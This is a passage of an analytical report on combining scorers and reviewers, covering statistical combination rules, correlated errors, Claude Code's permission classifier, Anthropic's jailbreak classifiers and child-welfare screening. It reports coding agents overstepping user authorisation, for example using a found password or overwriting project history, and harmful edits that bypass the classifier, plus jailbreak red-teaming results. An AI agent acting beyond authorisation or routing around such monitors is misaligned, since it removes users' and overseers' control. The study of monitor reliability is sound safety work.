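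The remaining dispute is whether an organisation would achieve more by putting the same effort into repairing the scorer. Anthropic's work on jailbreaks shows how hard it is to separate the effects of repair from those of added checks. Besides adding the probe, Anthropic replaced two classifiers, which had read requests and answers separately, with one that reads both together. This change was a repair because it gave the scorer information it had lacked. In tests by human attackers, it cut successful jailbreaks by more than half and increased computation by 50%. A fair comparison would use the same extra computation to run another separate classifier and count the successful attacks again.

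Repair only works if someone knows what is wrong, a disadvantage that such a comparison could miss. A second scorer or an experienced reviewer may reveal a fault that nobody had suspected, and the developers can then fix it. Supporters of repair can reply that an organisation often already knows about a fault, as with a tool that overestimates reoffending, and adds a scorer or reviewer because that is easier than changing the tool.

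Limits on an agent need a different measure, because they reduce the damage from each mistake and not the number of mistakes. For a coding agent,

expected damage = number of dangerous commands × miss rate × average damage per miss.

A second guard that halves the miss rate and a sandbox that halves the average damage are equally good by this formula. The second guard uses computing time and may block legitimate commands. The sandbox prevents the agent from doing some useful work, and may make it useless to a programmer who needs it to update a live database.

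## What a second score changes: rules for combining two verdicts

A combination rule turns two or more scores into one decision. A second scorer can prevent mistakes only if someone has decided what happens when the two verdicts differ. Depending on the rule chosen, the same pair of scorers can cut misses by four-fifths or nearly triple them.

### Flagging on either verdict or on both

Suppose Scorer A misses 10% of harmful cases, Scorer B misses 20%, and each raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless cases. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so a mistake by A doesn't change the chance that B is wrong about the same case.

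Under an "either" rule, the organisation flags a case if at least one scorer flags it. A harmful case gets through only if both miss it, which happens 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of the time. A harmless case passes only if both clear it, which happens 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so the false alarm rate is 9.75%.

Under a "both" rule, the organisation flags a case only if both scorers classify it as harmful. This rule catches 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of harmful cases and misses 28%. The false alarm rate drops to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. The table applies these rates to 100,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful.

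| Rule | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10% | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| B alone | 20% | 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| Either | 2% | 9.75% | 98 | 9,740 | 1.0% |
| Both | 28% | 0.25% | 72 | 250 | 22% |

There are 16 possible rules for combining two yes-or-no verdicts. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) points out that only three are worth considering if each test beats chance: "either", "both", and one of the tests on its own. Any other rule does worse on one kind of error without doing better on the other.

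The improvements in the table depend on independence much more than the drawbacks do. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, the "either" rule's false alarm rate for any two tests can't exceed the sum of their separate rates, and the "both" rule's detection rate can't fall below the sum of their detection rates minus 1. For A and B, that means at most 10% false alarms under "either" and at most 30% misses under "both", close to the figures in the table. The fall in misses to 2% isn't guaranteed, and it disappears if B misses every case that A misses.

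### Whether the second scorer earns its place

Lowering A's threshold would also reduce misses, so a fair test of B compares the two options at the same false alarm rate. Suppose A's scores for harmful and harmless cases follow two bell curves of equal width. If the organisation lowered A's threshold until false alarms reached 9.75%, A alone would miss about 5% of harmful cases, compared with 2% under the "either" rule. If it raised the threshold until false alarms fell to 0.25%, A alone would miss about 45%, compared with 28% under the "both" rule. As long as the two scorers' errors are independent, adding B therefore leads to fewer misses than changing A's threshold to reach the same false alarm rate.

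The choice between the rules depends on the base rate and on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Compared with A alone, the "either" rule avoids 8 misses per 100 harmful cases and adds 4.75 false alarms per 100 harmless ones. It therefore reduces the total harm when

harmful cases × 0.08 × c_miss > harmless cases × 0.0475 × c_FA.

With one harmful case in 1,000, this holds if a miss is more than about 593 times as bad as a false alarm. The "both" rule adds 18 misses per 100 harmful cases and removes 4.75 false alarms per 100 harmless ones. It is therefore better than A alone if a miss is less than about 264 times as bad as a false alarm. Between those two values, using A alone is best unless the organisation changes the thresholds.

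If one case in eight is harmful, the two values fall to about 4.2 and 1.8. An organisation that considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm should then use the "either" rule. If only one case in 1,000 is harmful, it should use the "both" rule with the same scorers.

### Adding the scores together

The "either" and "both" rules ignore how strongly each scorer leans towards its verdict. A weighted sum takes this into account. Developers often convert each probability p into log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at p = 0.5, and then calculate

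z(combined) = w × z(A) + (1 − w) × z(B).

The table uses w = 0.55 and converts the result back into a probability. The threshold is 0.50 throughout.

| Score from A | Score from B | Either | Both | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.55 | Flag | Pass | 0.47, pass |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | Flag | Pass | 0.75, flag |
| 0.001 | 0.9999 | Flag | Pass | 0.59, flag |

A weighted sum of two scores can correct one scorer's miss or false alarm if the other score is far enough in the opposite direction. If the threshold for the combined score is lower than those for the individual scores, the sum can also flag a case that both scorers put at 0.45. It can't catch a harmful case that both scorers give a very low score.

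The last row of the table shows how overconfidence can distort the result. A scores the case as almost certainly harmless, but B's more extreme score outweighs A's. If B often gives scores like 0.9999 when it is wrong, the weighted sum will repeat many of B's mistakes. Developers should therefore check the calibration of both scorers before adding their scores.

### Cascades

Running both scorers on every case is often unnecessary. Under the "both" rule, a case passes as soon as A clears it, so B only needs to run on the cases A flags. Under the "either" rule, A's flag is enough, so B only needs to run on the cases A clears. Böttcher and colleagues show that running the tests in sequence gives the same error rates as running them side by side. But when harm is rare, the two rules save very different amounts of work.

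| Cases that go on to B | Number out of 100,000 | Mistakes by A that B can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Those that A flags | 5,085 | False alarms |
| Those that A clears | 94,915 | Misses |
| Those that A scores in a middle band | Depends on the width of the band | Both kinds, but only within the band |

In a cascade, a scorer that needs little computation decides which cases go to one that needs more. Developers who want to save computation have a strong reason to send on only the flagged cases, as the table shows, but the cascade can't recover a harmful case that its first stage clears. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) notes that if the first medical test often misses a disease, many patients who have it never get the second test, however good that test is. In the example, replacing B with a perfect scorer would still leave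 10% of harmful cases undetected.

The usual remedy is to make the first stage very sensitive and accept its false alarms. HIV testing works this way, as *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains. Everyone gets a highly sensitive test, and only those who test positive get a highly specific one. Since few people need the second test, a health service can afford an expensive one.

Another kind of cascade uses the first scorer's verdict when its score is very high or very low and sends only the middle band to the second scorer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests this for Google's Gemini models. A probe that needs little compute, similar to the one in Anthropic's jailbreak defence, handles most cases, and a language model handles the other 8%. The combination had a lower error rate than either part alone, although the error bars are wide. This design can correct both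 false alarms and misses in the middle band, but not errors where the first score was very high or very low.

It is easy to misjudge what such a cascade adds. In *CT0* (2026), which describes a security model, a fast classifier with a threshold of 0.3 caught 88.9% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. A cascade that sent scores between 0.3 and 0.7 to a slower model reportedly caught 94.4% and wrongly flagged 14.8%. Both results can't come from the same scores, because a cascade that passes everything below 0.3 can't flag a request that the 0.3 threshold would have passed. Presumably the two tests used different versions or scales of the score. Lowering the fast classifier's threshold to 0.2 caught 95.5% and wrongly flagged 16.2%, almost the same trade-off, without the slower model, which the cascade ran on about a third of requests.

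### A second look in Claude Code

The permission classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is a cascade that follows the "both" rule. Anthropic published these results in March 2026.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real commands | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for instance by using a password it happened to find. The second stage reverses about 95% of the false alarms it receives. It also wrongly clears about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the data thefts that the first stage flagged.

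With only 52 cases, the 6.6% could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 17%, which overlaps with the range of roughly 9% to 30% for the full system. There is still little doubt about the direction of the change, because a second stage that sees only flagged actions can add misses but never remove them. The 6.6% may also be too low, since Anthropic adjusted the first stage using the same 52 actions. The collection contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

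Both stages use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nearly the same prompt, so the second stage is a second look by the same scorer. It works well for its purpose, which is to remove needless interruptions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected a dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might write "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the project's history, which the user never mentioned. This suggests that a useful second scorer would need to be better at identifying what the user had agreed to, because better detection of dangerous commands alone would not fix this mistake.

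Giving the classifier different information did not solve the problem either. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. A version that received only the commands, without the user's messages, had the lowest miss rate but blocked things that users had plainly requested. By August 2026, Anthropic had introduced "hard deny" rules, under which the classifier is meant never to approve sending code or secrets outside, even if the user asks. The updated classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands in a study that also involved paid testers.

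One pair of checks in auto mode comes closer to the "either" rule. A probe looks for hostile instructions in the files and web pages the agent reads, while the permission classifier examines the agent's commands without seeing those files or pages. An attacker has to get past both, but the probe only adds a warning to what the agent reads, so an attack can still succeed if the agent ignores the warning and the classifier allows the command.

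Fixed rules determine which actions reach the two-stage classifier. Ji and colleagues tested the consequences in April 2026 with 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file, so a harmful change could bypass the classifier.

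The whole system missed 81.0% of the harmful actions. Even among the 160 actions that the classifier examined, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates don't contradict Anthropic's, because the study's tasks were much harder than ordinary work. Improving the classifier could lower the 70.3% miss rate, but it wouldn't affect edits that never reach the classifier.

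### A probe and a separate classifier

The probe and the text classifier in Anthropic's jailbreak defence are much less alike. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how the system combines their scores. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the classifier also scores the conversation, and the system calculates

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

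The probe's score therefore still counts after the second scorer has run, whereas in Claude Code the second stage's verdict replaces the first. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so it cleared more than 99% of the conversations the probe had passed on.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three others. They paid people to look for jailbreaks. They counted a vulnerability as serious if a single strategy got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

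| System | Computation (oldest system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

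The saving in computation is large and well supported, but refusals fell by less than Anthropic's publicity suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop by comparing a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it published for its original system. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the cascade of two text classifiers refused even less.

The number of vulnerabilities found is too small to show that the new system is the hardest to break. At the rate found for the cascade of text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. The rates also come from separate campaigns, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the forbidden questions between them.

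A different test gives better evidence that combining the two scorers helps. Cunningham and colleagues collected about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems, excluding anyone whose attempts had been used in training. They set each scorer or combination to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats, so none could do better just by flagging more. The probe alone let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, slightly more than the better text classifier did. Combining the probe with that classifier gave the lowest rate, substantially below either alone. Combining two text classifiers helped only modestly, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to the stronger correlation between the classifiers' scores.

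The researchers chose the weights that worked best on the same attacks they used for the comparison, which normally exaggerates the benefit. The effect is probably small here, because equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the classifier. A bigger concern is that the researchers set the refusal rate on ordinary chats. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the text classifiers did, so chemists and biology students might get a disproportionate share of its false alarms.

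### Sending disagreements to a third opinion

An organisation can ask for a third opinion whenever two scorers disagree, instead of choosing in advance which verdict wins. With the error rates from the first example, A and B disagree on 26% of harmful cases and 9.5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 cases, 26 harmful and about 9,490 harmless ones would need a third opinion.

If the third opinion were always right, the miss rate would be 2%, as under the "either" rule, and the false alarm rate would be 0.25%, as under the "both" rule. If it came from another independent scorer with A's error rates, the rates would be 4.6% and about 0.7%, both lower than A's alone. The decisions would then be the same as in a majority vote among three scorers. Neither kind of third opinion would catch the two harmful cases that A and B both miss, because it is used only when A and B disagree.

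The main drawback is the number of reviews. A human arbitrator would see about 365 harmless disputed cases for each harmful one and might start to dismiss the flags too readily. Fanshawe and colleagues mention a method that takes less work, which is to classify a fixed proportion of disputed cases as positive at random. This can control the average error rates, but two patients with identical test results may get different diagnoses.

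In breast screening, two people often read each mammogram, and a further review, called arbitration, settles disputed cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates what would happen if an AI system replaced one of the two readers. People would do 46.4% fewer readings before arbitration, but arbitration readings would rise by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time would still fall by 32.1%. The person and the AI system would find more cancers overall than two people, but they would miss 40 that the two people had found, 35 of which were high-risk.

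Finding a cancer at the first reading doesn't help if the arbitrators then reject the finding. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used records from 50,000 women at two British screening centres and had 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 cases. After arbitration, a person paired with an AI system did no worse than two people, within a 5% margin, at detecting cancer and avoiding false alarms. The arbitrators removed many of the AI system's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancer was diagnosed later, before or at the next screening.

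## Whether two automated scorers make different mistakes

The fall in misses from 10% to 2% in the earlier example depended on Scorer B's errors being independent of Scorer A's. Most real pairs of scorers share more errors than independent scorers would, but not all of them.

### The joint miss formula

Let a be Scorer A's miss rate and b be Scorer B's. For each harmful case, write down a 1 for a scorer that misses it and a 0 for a scorer that catches it. This gives one list for A and one for B, and r is the correlation between the two lists. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The share of harmful cases that both miss is

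P(both miss) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

If the two scorers' misses are unrelated, their joint miss rate is the product ab. Correlation between the misses adds the rest. The results below are for two scorers that each miss 10%.

| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of A's misses that B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 nearly quadruples the number of cases both scorers miss, but B still catches most of what A misses.

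When two scorers have different miss rates, the correlation between their misses (r) can't reach 1, because they can't miss exactly the same cases. If A misses 10% and B misses 20%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.67, which occurs when B misses everything that A misses. A developer who read 0.67 as "two-thirds overlap" would expect B to catch some of A's misses, but it would catch none of them.

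The formula also shows when adding B stops helping. In the earlier example, A alone would miss about 5% at the pair's false alarm rate. The pair's joint miss rate reaches that level when r is about 0.26. If the false alarms overlap as much as the misses do, the pair raises fewer false alarms, and B helps until r reaches about 0.37. Above that, the organisation would do better to lower A's threshold and not use B.

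Developers have to calculate r on harmful cases, because two scorers that are each right about 99% of all cases will agree on at least 98% of them, whether or not they miss the same harmful ones.

### Why separately built scorers fail together

Two teams that never spoke to each other can still produce scorers that make mistakes on the same cases, because some cases are harder than others for almost everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) made this argument about computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, and it applies equally well to risk scores.

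Imagine all the scorers that developers might have built for a task. Let θ(x) be the proportion of them that would miss a particular harmful case x. If we pick two scorers at random, the probability that both miss that case is θ(x)². Averaging over all harmful cases gives

P(both miss) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, so scorers picked this way will, on average, miss the same cases more often than they would if their misses were unrelated. In the example below, a tenth of harmful cases are hard.

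| Harmful cases | Share of the total | Each scorer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 80% | 64% |
| All | 100% | 8.9% | 6.4% |

If the two scorers' misses were unrelated, their joint miss rate would be 0.089², or 0.8%. The actual rate is about eight times that, a correlation of 0.69. Neither scorer copied the other, but about nine in ten of A's misses are hard cases, so B has a 72% chance of missing a case that A missed, compared with 8.9% overall.

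A majority vote doesn't help here. With three such scorers, at least two miss a hard case about 90% of the time, and the overall miss rate is 9.0%, slightly higher than with one scorer. Flagging a case when any of the three flags it would reduce the miss rate to 5.1%.

Eckhardt and Lee constructed an example using difficulty levels for the inputs that they thought plausible but had not measured. Each program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, as is usually assumed, a majority vote among five would reduce failures by a factor of more than 100,000. When some inputs were harder than others, the factor was about 100, and it took 17 programs instead of five to get below one failure in a billion.

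They also doubted that one correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together, since this varies with the input. In the table, the two scorers' misses are unrelated among the hard cases, so r is zero there, but an attacker who sends only hard cases gets 64% of them past both. Even when the correlation on a set of attacks is low, many attacks can therefore get past both scorers if each one misses most of them.

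*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an extension of this argument, by Littlewood and Miller, to teams that have to use different methods. Cases that are hard for a scorer built one way may be easy for a scorer built another way. If Scorer C had the same miss rates as A, but a different tenth of the harmful cases were hard for it, both scorers would miss only about 0.17% of harmful cases, compared with 0.8% if their misses were unrelated. A developer choosing a second scorer should therefore look for one with different hard cases, which separate development alone won't ensure.

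### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers debated this question long before guard models existed. In 1977, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from the same specification without communicating and a system compares the outputs. They conjectured that separate teams would rarely make the same mistake. Engineers soon used pairs of programs in the wing controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling.

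In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million simulated cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested thoroughly.

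The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But in 1,255 cases, more than one program failed. If failures were unrelated, we would expect about 126 such cases, based on the programs' individual failure rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from different universities also shared failures, so common teaching can't fully explain the overlap.

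Avizienis and some of his former students objected that the experiment used a casual development process, and that a disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had shown this. A NASA experiment with 20 programs used a development method close to the critics' own, and its researchers also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

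In their reply, they also report that some programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in quite different parts of the code. Comparing two scorers' designs may therefore not show that the scorers miss the same cases.

A second program may still be useful. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, used the data from the 27 programs to calculate how well every possible group of three would do by majority vote.

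| Arrangement | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 698 |
| Majority of three, on average | 37 |
| Majority of three, if failures were unrelated | about 1 |

The vote made the system 19 times as reliable, but it would have been more than 600 times as reliable if the errors had been independent. Redundancy was therefore a large improvement, though anyone who assumed independence would have badly overestimated the system's safety.

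Results varied widely around the average, and some groups of three did worse than some single programs. In the NASA experiment, the improvement ranged from about 2 times to 64 times, depending on which sensor failures the researchers simulated. Les Hatton had argued that several ordinary programs would generally be a better investment than one excellent program. Littlewood and colleagues replied that this was not a reliable general rule, because the benefit of voting increased with program quality in one dataset and tended to decrease with it in the other.

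Risk scores probably won't improve by the same amount. The missile programs were tested on cases with exact right answers and failed on fewer than one in 1,000 on average. Guard models often miss 10% or more of harmful cases, and people may disagree about which cases are harmful. But some cases are hard for everyone in both settings, which is why failures are shared.

### Language models that share wrong answers

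Many developers would choose a language model from another company as a second scorer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how much such models' errors differ, using more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Helm covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions.

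For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On Helm, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection.

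Kim and colleagues then tested which features of a pair of models were associated with agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. On Helm, it was only 2 points higher for models from the same developer, but more than 5 points higher for each standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model. On both leaderboards, more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different developers.

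Shared errors also distort tests in which one model judges another's work. If the judge would have made the same mistake, it accepts the wrong answer. In the Helm data, every judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. A company that used one guard model to estimate another's miss rate could get a wrong estimate in the same way.

The 60% figure is not a joint miss rate, so it would be wrong to use it as r in the formula. A guard model can miss a case only by calling it safe, so two guards that miss the same case always agree. How often both are wrong is what matters for a safeguard, and the leaderboard figure does not measure that.

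#### Results from 2026

Several more recent studies measured shared errors directly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used language models as judges that pick the better of two answers. On RewardBench, a standard test for such judges, the average error correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42. Between Google's own Gemini models it was 0.40, so choosing a judge from another company did not noticeably reduce shared errors. But the average correlation between a leading model and a judge with publicly available weights was only 0.07.

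These correlations would greatly affect how many harmful cases a pair of guards misses. Suppose the first guard misses 10% of harmful cases. If the second guard also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.42, then 4.8% of harmful cases get past both. If the second guard instead misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.07, only 4.0% get past both. The weaker guard is therefore the better second check, provided its false alarms are tolerable.

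The six leading models had an average correlation of 0.44. By a standard formula, their combined votes carry about as much information as the votes of two independent judges (6/(1 + 5 × 0.44) ≈ 1.9).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* doesn't identify why the leading models share so many errors, but varying difficulty is one possible reason. In the earlier table, suppose both scorers improve until they catch every easy case. Each scorer's miss rate falls from 8.9% to 8.0%, but the share of harmful cases that both miss stays at 6.4%. The correlation between their errors rises from 0.69 to 0.78 because all the remaining misses are hard cases. Correlation can therefore rise because the models have improved, but better models may improve a pair less than their individual scores suggest.

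The same researchers repeated the test on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety-related comparisons, and found almost the same average correlation among the leading models. This task is closer to a guard model's work than a general knowledge test is, but choosing the better of two answers differs from deciding whether a single command is dangerous.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. The majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weak models outvoting strong ones may explain some of the gap between the vote and the best model, but it can't explain all of it unless many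 of the models were very weak. If 15 models made independent errors and each was right only 70% of the time, their majority vote would be right 95% of the time.

Error correlations are even higher in forecasting, though they are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. But if two forecasters both give an event a well-founded 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7 even though neither made a mistake. Some of the correlation therefore comes from outcomes that nobody could have predicted. Child welfare scores have the same problem, since some removals follow events that occur after the call, and no second scorer can catch those cases.

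Scorers can also be confident in the mistakes they share. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all gave wrong answers to the same 6 of 46 difficult science questions, and the mistakes that GPT-4.1 shared with the Claude models tended to be answers that each model gave consistently. The sample is too small to show that the models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would produce. Still, the result illustrates how a system that refers only doubtful or disputed cases to a person could miss errors that its scorers share and make confidently.

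### When a different model finds more errors

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a review by another company's model catches more errors than a second review by the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Song ran 900 review sessions with Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and a program counted how many planted errors each review identified.

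A Claude review in a fresh session and a GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference. But on the 29 pieces of work for which Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore have come largely from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer.

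Song's counts let us calculate a correlation for the mixed pair. Claude missed 94 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed the same 65. If their misses had been unrelated, we would expect about 54 shared misses. The correlation is about 0.31, so their misses were related but far from identical.

Other results suggest that the models did have different weaknesses. Of the planted errors that at least one of two reviews found, both reviews found 52% to 62% when they were by the same model, and 37% to 46% when one was by Claude and the other by another company's model. Claude had the best combined score for detection and accuracy on code, but all the other companies' models did better than Claude on tutorials. The smallest of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better on its own than Claude did when reviewing its own work, so using a different model was not enough by itself.

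This is a small, single-author preprint about finding defects, not scoring risk. Claude both produced the work and planted the errors, nobody checked by hand whether the program matched findings correctly, and some of the records of Claude's reviews can't be verified. The main comparison used one of the more favourable combinations of runs. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. The ranges don't overlap, which is encouraging, but the pairs reuse the same few runs.

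### Which differences have evidence behind them

Two scorers can differ in their inputs, their training data, what they predict and who built them. The evidence that these differences lead to different mistakes is uneven. It is weakest for using scorers from different developers, which is the easiest difference to buy.

Using scorers from different developers does little to ensure that they make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share somewhat more errors, but the effect was small on Helm, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found almost no difference among leading models. The 27 missile programs all had different authors and still shared failures. Adding a scorer from a second company may be worthwhile for other reasons, such as getting a stronger model, and Song's results are consistent with that.

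Giving two scorers different inputs is the best-supported way to make their mistakes differ. Engineers have long used this approach, which they call functional diversity, for instance by equipping an aircraft with several instruments that measure its speed or altitude by different physical principles. Among AI safeguards, Anthropic got more benefit from combining a probe of a model's internal computations with a text classifier than from combining two text classifiers. That is one company's result on one kind of attack, but it fits the theory that a second scorer is more useful when it errs on different cases from the first.

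The case for training a second scorer on different data rests more on reasoning than on measurement. A second scorer fitted to the same records would reproduce most of their faults, as in the asthma example, but other records may have the same gaps. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) links shared failures to differences in how models were made, but those differences include more than training data. The low correlation between leading models and models with public weights could also reflect differences in data, size or training method.

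Giving the two scorers different targets could matter a great deal, but none of these studies tests it. A model that predicts illness might identify the sick patients ImpactPro misses because their costs are low, if its records contain other signs of poor health. But scores with different targets can differ even when both are right, so someone has to decide what a difference means.

None of these studies counts how often two deployed guard models let the same dangerous command through. A developer could count this, but would learn little from a small test. Anthropic had 52 real dangerous actions for testing auto mode. If two scorers each missed 10% of such actions, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing no joint misses in 52 cases, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the pair was almost perfect. With 1,000 harmful cases, we would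 expect about 37 joint misses at that correlation and 10 if the misses were unrelated, so the developer could usually tell the difference.

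## Whether human reviewers catch wrong scores

Human reviewers may have information that automated scorers lack, but this helps only if they reject wrong scores more often than right ones. An organisation usually can't check whether they do, because it doesn't know which scores were wrong. Researchers were able to check in Allegheny County because of a technical fault in the county's child welfare tool.

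### A fault at the Allegheny hotline

After the Allegheny tool launched in August 2016, some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with several earlier referrals could appear to have none. Screeners saw the resulting scores without knowing about the fault. Researchers later calculated what the scores should have been.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed and correct scores for 11,802 calls up to December 2017, excluding calls where staff had no choice. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject a call that the tool had flagged as high-risk. Staff sent 66% of flagged calls for investigation, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

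The difference was larger for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had relied only on the displayed score, the two shares would have been the same. The results of the investigations support the screeners' judgement, since more than half of the investigated calls with understated scores led the county to open a case for services, compared with 15% of the others in that band. For calls that should have had a flag, staff investigated at roughly the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

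Screeners were in a good position to correct this fault because they had heard the caller and could look up the family in the county's database. The entries there were right, and the mistake was only in what the tool retrieved. A screener would find it much harder to correct a score that was wrong because the records themselves were misleading, as in the asthma example.

### What the revised analysis changed

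In 2022 the same researchers published a revised analysis of 23,626 calls, of which 10,946 came after the launch. The table shows how often the later calls had the right flag.

| | Should have had a flag | Should not have had a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Flag displayed | 891 | 41 |
| No flag displayed | 1,958 | 8,056 |

The fault hid more than two-thirds of the flags that should have appeared but created only 41 false ones, so there is little evidence on how staff treated false flags. If the original 57% came from about 41 calls, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 72%, which includes the 66% for all flags.

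The revision also reports a regression comparing calls with the same correct score, controlling for month, screener and type of allegation. The odds that staff would investigate a call were about 2.4 times as high with a mistaken flag as without one, though this was not statistically significant at the researchers' strict threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.02). Mistakenly flagged calls were also less likely to lead to services once investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues read this as a slight tendency towards automation bias. It is compatible with the original finding, since staff may partly discount a mistaken flag and still investigate more often than they would have without it.

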